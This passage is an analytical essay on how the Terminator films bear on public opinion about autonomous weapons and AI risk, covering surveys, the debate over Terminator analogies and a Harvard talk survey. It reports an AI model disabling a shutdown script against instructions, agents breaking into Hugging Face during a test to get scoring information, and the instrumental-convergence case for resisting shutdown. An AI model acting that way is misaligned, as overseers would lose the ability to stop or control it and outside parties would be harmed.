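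Showing people films would be a stronger treatment, but it would still need a comparison. Pintér describes a 2024 study by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini in which 128 engineering students answered questions after watching science fiction films and reading an article on how people interact with robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. That belief is much more relevant to AI risk than opposition to a weapon is, but Pintér points out that the study doesn't show what the students thought beforehand, so they may already have held this opinion.

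### The effect among science fiction fans

The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because people choose which films they watch. It need not contradict the survey by Riek and colleagues, in which people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. The two surveys measured different outcomes, and a person can want a robot to fetch the shopping while opposing armed robots.

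The finding that fans were more opposed when the questions about films came first is more interesting, because Young and Carpenter did randomise the order. It also makes psychological sense, since a question about films can only remind people of what they have seen, and fans have seen more robot films.

However, the most devoted viewers were only a small part of the sample. If they made up a tenth of it, or 100 people, with 50 asked about films first and 50 asked about them last, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more between the two groups. As in other small experiments, even a real effect is probably smaller than the one measured.

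Testing several subgroups also makes a false positive more likely, as testing twelve films did for Riek and colleagues. This criticism applies less to Young and Carpenter than to researchers who search for a subgroup after the main result disappoints them. According to Pintér, Young and Carpenter set out to test the influence of familiarity with science fiction, along with the wording, the reminder and the frightening or hopeful message of the films.

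The order of the questions creates a subtler problem. Half the participants reported their viewing after answering the questions on weapons. Someone who had just been worrying about a machine that picks its own targets might more easily remember seeing *RoboCop*, and so count as a heavier viewer. The fans in one half would then differ slightly from the fans in the other. A tick list probably keeps this distortion small, but a new survey could avoid it by asking about films a week or two earlier.

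A repeat of the experiment would need to recruit many more fans and state in advance how many films make someone a fan. There is little sign that anyone has done this. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode and colleagues (2024) still say relatively little is known about whether stories about AI influence the public, and they list Young and Carpenter's work among single-country studies.

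### Frightening franchises and friendly killers

The last row of the table is the most relevant to redeemed machines, but it compares franchises rather than characters. *Terminator* was among the frightening franchises, with the friendly T-800 not treated separately, and *Star Trek* was among the hopeful ones. *Star Trek* isn't a story of redeemed machines either, since its hopefulness is about human society as a whole.

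In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), Carpenter gives examples from film and television of armed robots that fight on the human side, and asks why the robot uprising dominates the political debate when Hollywood offers so many other images. She suspects that people were already uneasy about machines that kill by themselves and picked the stories that matched their unease. If so, a person who dislikes autonomous weapons will mention the apocalypse in a film like *Terminator 2*, even though the film also has a robot protector.

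The comparison can't settle whether the tone of a story matters, because viewers weren't assigned to franchises and plenty of Americans have seen both.

### The reasons people gave

The survey also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. One person who had ticked "not sure" wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Another thought that good ideas tend to fall into the hands of corrupt or dangerous people, and a third thought such a weapon was dangerous enough with a human controlling it. Carpenter had classified half of the answers when she first reported the results, and in those the most common reason for favouring the weapons was that they would protect American troops.

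Only a few people mentioned science fiction, which Young and Carpenter take as a sign that the opposition comes from real concerns about the weapons. This is some evidence for their view, although a fear of "error" could have started with a film. The remark about the Terminator could also be just a figure of speech. Pintér cites British focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, where people often referred to science fiction jokingly, as shorthand for opinions they held for other reasons.

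Carpenter also found more opposition among educated and well-informed people, which doesn't suggest that they were confusing films with real events. She found the most opposition among active-duty troops, but a representative sample of 1,000 people would include only about six of them.

### Ed Finn's argument

Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, thinks stories about rogue machines do harm. In a November 2018 *New York Times* article, which Young and Carpenter quote, he called worrying about such machines "a dangerous way to think about A.I.", because stories influence decisions about how AI systems should operate. Bleeding Cool's *New York Times and Washington Post Have a Killer Robot Duel* quotes him asking for better stories about the everyday ways AI is already changing the world. He wanted more about accountability, effective policy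 and public understanding of the technology.

Young and Carpenter answered that killer-robot fiction had no measurable effect on most people. Bleeding Cool's writer wondered whether the result for fans proved Finn right. Neither reply fully addresses Finn's argument, because the survey measured whether people opposed a weapon, while much of his complaint is about what they fail to think about. Someone could oppose autonomous weapons just as much after a film as before it, yet worry only about a robot uprising and not about who should answer for a mistaken strike. Testing this would require asking viewers to rank several dangers or choose which safeguard to fund first.

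Finn was also writing about decisions, and officials make most decisions about weapons. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asking how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do. Work used the film to describe the problem vividly and raise the fear of falling behind, which campaigners for a ban would not want. But his department had been following other countries' weapons programmes for years, and he might have worried just as much without the word "Terminators".

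In ASU News' *Why seeing robots in pop culture is important*, Finn says science fiction lets people work through the ethics of a technology before it exists, and gives those without a doctorate in AI a vocabulary for discussing it. But he objects to hearing the same few stories over and over.

### What changes opinion on autonomous weapons

Other experiments have moved opinion by telling people what the weapons would be for or how they might fail. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive when he presented autonomous weapons as more necessary. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that all his scenarios except the baseline favoured the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had described weapons that turned on their masters.

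Horowitz denied the bias in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). He argued that a question without context is also flawed, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and many people have no settled opinion. Carpenter's 55% is a better guide to people's first reaction, while Horowitz's results are a better guide to how they might respond once a government had made its case.

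A later experiment avoids some of this dispute by varying what people were told about a drawback of the weapons, the risk of hitting the wrong target. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports this preregistered study, run in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk changed people's support, while the type of enemy didn't. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, likewise found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Both experiments gave people a fact or an argument to consider, whereas giving the same weapon a new name does not.

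UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts was working on what an agreement might contain and was due to report to a review conference in Geneva that November. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can stop it from recommending a ban.

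## The Terminator in the public argument about AI risk

Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made little difference to opinion on them. The Terminator also comes up in the wider argument about AI risk, often because someone is complaining about the comparison. Some people who fear that AI could escape control think the films make that fear look ridiculous, while some who don't share the fear think the films make such an escape look far too likely. Others defend the comparison as broadly accurate. Critics and defenders are often talking about different machines, because a critic may be picturing Schwarzenegger with a shotgun while a defender is thinking of Skynet.

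### Skynet in the argument, a T-800 in the picture

Emilia Javorsky is a director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in ...". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar complaint about early coverage of his company, according to Reason's *The Terminator*. Neither seems to have counted the articles, but the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears* also describes the T-800's chrome skull as a routine choice of picture editors. The protector in *Terminator 2* has the same skull under his skin, but an editor who wanted readers to think of him would presumably show him with John.

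When people mention the Terminator in speech or writing, they usually mean Skynet, although it barely features in the 1984 film, where the BBC counts two uses of its name. *Terminator 2* gives a fuller account when the T-800 explains to Sarah and John how the war began. The journalist Matthew Yglesias played this scene on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, and NPR's *Cineplexity* played it in September 2026 in a discussion of films about killer AI. So when the reformed T-800 appears in the public argument, he is describing the harm Skynet did. Hardly anyone cites his change of sides as evidence that people could make a dangerous AI safe.

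In KIRO 7's *Is Skynet coming?*, a Yahoo article about what *Terminator 2* got right and wrong, the technology analyst Yulin Wang thinks robots that picked up human friendliness and kindness could do society enormous good, while robots that picked up lying and cheating could be disastrous. The NPR presenter Scott Detrow's view is more typical. His lesson from the films was that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you, and the scene in *Terminator 2* that had always frightened him was the nuclear blast.

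### Too silly or too frightening

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes AI risk seriously, told Yglesias as a guest on *The Weeds* that the risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She said that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on the real problem by making it sound ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for about two decades, had similarly complained in a 2018 interview that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. He said that no sensible person expected computers to become spiteful for no reason.

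Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has the opposite worry. In a chapter of his book *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), he complains about "the Terminator narrative of AI". In a passage quoted by the BBC, he writes that this story makes people worry about things they probably needn't and distracts them from things they should worry about. Bi, who later interviewed him, quotes a blunter heading from the book, "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The singularity is the supposed point at which machines become clever enough to improve themselves and escape human control.

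Wooldridge gives his reasons in the Hertford College essay *Should we fear The Terminator?*. He does not find it "remotely plausible" that people will wake up one morning to find superintelligent machines. He borrows a comparison from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, pointing out that nobody built the Boeing 747 by surprise in a garden shed. The plane took years of expensive engineering, and he thinks general AI would take longer.

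That objection is fair against a machine that comes from nowhere, but in *Terminator 2* a large defence contractor builds Skynet with government money, after the company's computers have flown bombers without a failure. Skynet's makers know they are building it, and only its behaviour surprises them. Wooldridge also relied on the fact that the AI of the time could do only narrow tasks, such as driving a car or playing a particular game. That was reasonable before ChatGPT, but it is a poor description of the systems people use now.

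Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* also argues that the films distract people from real dangers, such as AI weapons and lost jobs. It adds that the urge to dominate seems to be linked to testosterone rather than intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it. This may well be true, but Skynet shows no desire to dominate people until its makers try to switch it off.

The two complaints can't both be right about the same viewer, because a film can't leave someone thinking that AI risk is both too silly to discuss and far too likely. They could be right about different viewers, in which case the effects might cancel out. Reason asserts without evidence that killer machines on screen make people more afraid of AI than they should be. The American surveys of 2020 found little sign of this. A frightening film can also attract someone to a technology. According to a profile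 cited by the BBC, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, enjoyed *The Terminator* in 1984 because it made neural networks look promising, though he now fears that AI could wipe out humanity.

The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) give the most developed version of the distraction argument in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger and climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat. Both animals are endangered, but the tiger attracts far more concern. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for the climate.

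They have no data on whether people who worry about AI worry less about the climate. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, which makes it hard to say that anybody worries about it too much. They accept that a well-made film could usefully increase worry about climate change without adding any evidence, provided people had worried too little before, and someone defending the Skynet story could make the same argument about AI.

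There is also an argument against starting from any film, even an accurate one. A screenwriter has to pick one future and fill in the details, while an honest forecaster would list many and admit to being unsure which is most likely. Someone who asks whether AI will turn out like Skynet has already set aside most of the other possibilities, even if they don't believe the film. People talk about what the fictional Skynet did in the tone they would use for a real accident, such as Chernobyl.

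The same objection applies to hopeful stories. The T-800 who learns not to kill is no better evidence about real machines than Skynet is, since Cameron could have written either differently. But refusing to mention the films won't stop listeners from thinking of them, so a speaker may have to discuss Skynet anyway.

### The defence of the comparison

In early 2022 a pseudonymous writer, skluug, replied to Piper and Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk. skluug considered the danger in *Terminator 2* real, apart from the time travel, because people may one day build an AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals. Both ideas are plausible enough for a popular film, and together they summarize the case for taking AI risk seriously.

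skluug then points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the 1984 film, Reese says that it saw all people as a threat and chose extermination. In *Terminator 2* it fights back when its makers try to switch it off. Critics who complain about hatred may be thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), in which a program calls human beings a disease.

The post also suggests a less flattering motive for rejecting the comparison. People think the plot of *Terminator* is silly, and advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug considers denying the resemblance dishonest if it is real, and also bad tactics. A listener who is told that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then hears a description of machines killing everybody, will wonder what they have misunderstood. BBC recalls an example from the sitcom *Silicon Valley*, in which a software founder loses a focus group's confidence by assuring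 them that his product won't become sentient and take over the world.

Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He would answer the question "Like the Terminator?" with "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is about a defence system that decides humanity is the threat. Without that explanation, anyone who compares AI risk to *The Terminator* may seem to be predicting androids like Schwarzenegger's character, because most people remember the films for his fights. Yglesias concedes that he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

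He also argues, less convincingly, that AI researchers who dismiss the danger dislike the films, and that this is good evidence that researchers who see the danger should embrace them. But a comparison can annoy complacent people and still mislead everyone else. Wooldridge and Piper dislike the comparison for different reasons, and the public could misunderstand AI in both of the ways they fear.

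skluug also hopes that fiction could win support for work on AI risk, as it may have done for asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to build political backing for tracking asteroids in the 1990s. However, a comet had hit Jupiter a few years earlier, so people had just seen that such collisions happen, and Ord himself doubted that the success would carry over to other risks.

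Neither the critics nor the defenders appear to have tested how the comparison affects listeners. Researchers could explain AI risk to three groups, telling one that the risk resembles Skynet, another that it doesn't, and the third nothing about films, then ask everyone how likely and serious they think the risk is. Until somebody does this, advice about whether to mention the Terminator rests on guesses about how audiences react.

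### What the films get right

The films are most realistic in showing that people give Skynet its power. In *Terminator 2* the government removes human decisions from strategic defence and puts Skynet in charge. Agar and Vilaça rightly object that a chatbot trained on web pages is very unlikely to learn America's nuclear launch codes from Reddit or Wikipedia, but Skynet doesn't need to steal any codes. Even a fairly stupid system could start a war if it controlled the missiles, so this danger doesn't require a superintelligence.

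They are also right that an AI could have a reason to resist being switched off. Very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A system whose only goal is to keep a warehouse's shelves full can't fill them once someone has turned it off, so staying on helps it reach that goal, even if it has no feelings about its own existence. The same is true of a system whose goal is to win chess games or to defend the United States.

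The BBC sees a contradiction between the two films. In the first, Skynet takes its orders to an absurd extreme, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that won't stop fetching water. In the second, it acts out of self-interest, which the BBC treats as a more human failing, like resentment or hunger for power. But Skynet could defend itself without any such human motive. If its job is to protect the country and it expects to do that job better than anyone else, it can resist its makers because it is still trying to follow orders.

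There is some evidence from real systems, though on a much smaller scale. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model working through a set of maths problems sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. It may have done so only to finish the problems, but the warehouse system would resist shutdown for the same reason.

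An AI that doesn't hate people could still harm them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist quoted by KIRO 7, says that a very clever AI would have no more interest in enslaving people than people have in enslaving cactuses, and that this lack of interest will protect humanity to some extent. But people also destroy cactuses without hating them, for example when they clear land for a car park.

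### What the films get wrong

Humanoid soldiers take up most of the screen time but have the least to do with AI risk. A system that could copy itself between computers, or that already controlled weapons, wouldn't need humanoid robots to attack people. *AI risk summary published in “The Conversation”* notes that Schwarzenegger's character has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the quality people should fear. That is a good objection to the T-800 but not to Skynet, which Reese calls "a new order of intelligence".

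Skynet falls short of this description, however. skluug admits that the war is a broadly fair fight and that the machines never do anything especially clever. The plot needs people to have a chance of winning. An AI far more intelligent than its opponents presumably wouldn't give them that chance, so skluug concludes that the real danger could be worse than *Terminator*. The films are reassuring even without the reformed T-800, because they suggest that people could lose control of an AI and still regain it by fighting.

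In Slow Boring, Yglesias argues that *Terminator 2* is also too optimistic about prevention. He calls Sarah Connor naive for thinking she can avert the apocalypse by destroying one research programme, since the American military would carry on, partly because its rivals would. He doesn't think the third film is as good as the first two, but he likes that it shows Sarah's efforts only delayed Skynet. He thinks a national ban would give China the lead, so people will have to work out how to build a safe AI. He says much less about whether countries could agree to stop together.

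A sudden takeover by a single machine is only one of the outcomes that researchers fear. In a Vox article, the journalist Dylan Matthews used two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano to explain that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *Terminator*. In one of them, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. But Christiano, in a correction that skluug quotes, said he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. That makes the scenario rather similar to *Terminator*.

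Other films may be closer than *The Terminator* to what has happened so far. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, told NPR that he thought first of *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him locked in to die. Viewers realise only in the last few minutes that they never knew what the robot was thinking. Brumfiel connected this with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, though nobody had told them to. METR thought they were mainly after information on how the test was scored.

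### Cameron on real AI

Cameron has often talked about real AI since ChatGPT appeared, usually about its use in weapons. In a 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV, he said he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He thought the greatest danger was an arms race, in which each side builds military AI because it expects the other to. Schwarzenegger went further that year. Reason magazine quotes him as saying that Cameron had "predicted the future" and, wrongly, that machines becoming self-aware and taking over had become a reality.

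The BBC quotes Cameron telling *The Ringer* that the first two films are "more germane now" than when they came out, because AI has gone from a fantasy to something people have to deal with. He also told *Empire* that he was planning a new Terminator film that would drop most of the series' accumulated plot but keep the idea of powerless people facing an AI. Despite his worries about AI, he joined the board of Stability AI, best known for its image-generating software, in 2024.

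In his most hopeful remark, made in a 2025 interview with *Rolling Stone*, he wondered whether superintelligence might be the answer to three threats to humanity that were peaking together: damage to the natural world, nuclear weapons and superintelligence itself. He stressed that he wasn't predicting it. He still saw a danger of a *Terminator*-style apocalypse if countries connected AI to their weapons, including nuclear ones. He said that decisions in war now have to be so fast that it might take a superintelligence to make them, though he hoped that people would keep a human in the loop.

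This is a hope about what a superintelligence might do for people. Cameron didn't suggest that a hostile AI could be redeemed by the people around it, as the T-800 is by John. He also doesn't seem to offer the T-800 as a model for engineers, which fits his view that the films are really about people. When he applies the films to real AI, he talks about Skynet, like everyone else.

### The rise in viewing

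By the autumn of 2026 the films were topical again. The Hugging Face attack was in the news, and in September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, told NPR that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". On 23 October, TheWrap published figures suggesting that people were turning to old films about AI. In *'Terminator' Surges in Streaming Viewership as AI Panic Triggers 'Anxiety Rewatch' Trend*, Hamilton (2026) describes these films as a way for audiences to process the news.

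The figures come from Parrot Analytics, a company that sells data on the popularity of films and television. The table uses the fuller account in The Express Tribune's *'The Terminator' sees streaming demand rise amid growing AI concerns* (2026).

| Measure | Title | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide streaming revenue since 2020 | *Terminator* franchise | Nearly $300 million |
| Worldwide streaming revenue since 2020 | *The Matrix* | $132 million |
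| Worldwide streaming revenue since 2020 | *Blade Runner* | $56 million |
| US streaming revenue up to the first quarter of 2026 | *Terminator* franchise | $169 million |
| US demand, ranked among films from before 2000 | *The Terminator* | 20th in 2023, 6th in 2026 |
| Worldwide demand, ranked among classic films | *Terminator 2* | 40th in 2023, 2nd in 2026 |

None of these figures is a count of viewers. Parrot uses a model to estimate how much of a streaming service's subscriber income each title brings in. Its measure of demand also draws on activity such as searches and social media posts, so arguments about whether AI is like Skynet could push the films up the rankings even if nobody watched them.

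The surge also began earlier than the headline suggests. Revenue growth sped up in early 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and the American revenue figure stops in the first quarter of 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack. The figure of nearly $170 million is the whole franchise's total up to that quarter, though TheWrap's subheading credits it to the 1984 film "in the first quarter alone". One film could hardly have earned in three months more than half of what the whole series had earned worldwide in about six years.

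The demand rankings list *Terminator 2* separately from the first film, but the revenue figures don't. *Terminator 2* rose much further in the rankings, but this doesn't establish that worried people wanted the Terminator who protects children. Its ranking is worldwide while the first film's is American, so the two aren't comparable. *Terminator 2* is also more popular in general, and viewers may have chosen it for its chase scenes.

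Even so, the timing suggests that concern about AI can lead people to watch films about it, which would make any survey that links viewing to worry harder to interpret. But Parrot didn't ask viewers what they thought of AI, and other things changed after 2023. Netflix released an animated series, *Terminator Zero*, in August 2024, and the first film had its fortieth anniversary that October. A film can also gain viewers just by moving to a service with more subscribers.

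### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk on AI risk. The survey gives some idea of how far a direct argument can change beliefs about that risk. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35, and took questions for another 13.

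Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. This is a nearly direct measure of perceived AI risk. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, which the researchers calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people stayed in the same range, and those who had heard least about the subject moved most.

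| Heard about AI risk before | People | Higher afterwards | Same | Lower afterwards | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People's confidence in their estimates of the risk also rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

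The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke they already thought a catastrophe was about as likely as not. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies. In a poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

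The change is also uncertain. There was no comparison group, and people answered the second survey straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Some of those who skipped the second survey may have been the least persuaded. Soares also co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

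If the figures are roughly right, six in ten people in a receptive audience did not change their minds after an hour with Soares, one of the idea's best-known advocates. The ending of a film makes no explicit argument about real AI, so a single viewing is unlikely to change the average viewer's estimate by more than Soares did. But he spoke to 180 people once, whereas tens of millions have seen *Terminator 2*, many of them as children who had never heard of AI risk.
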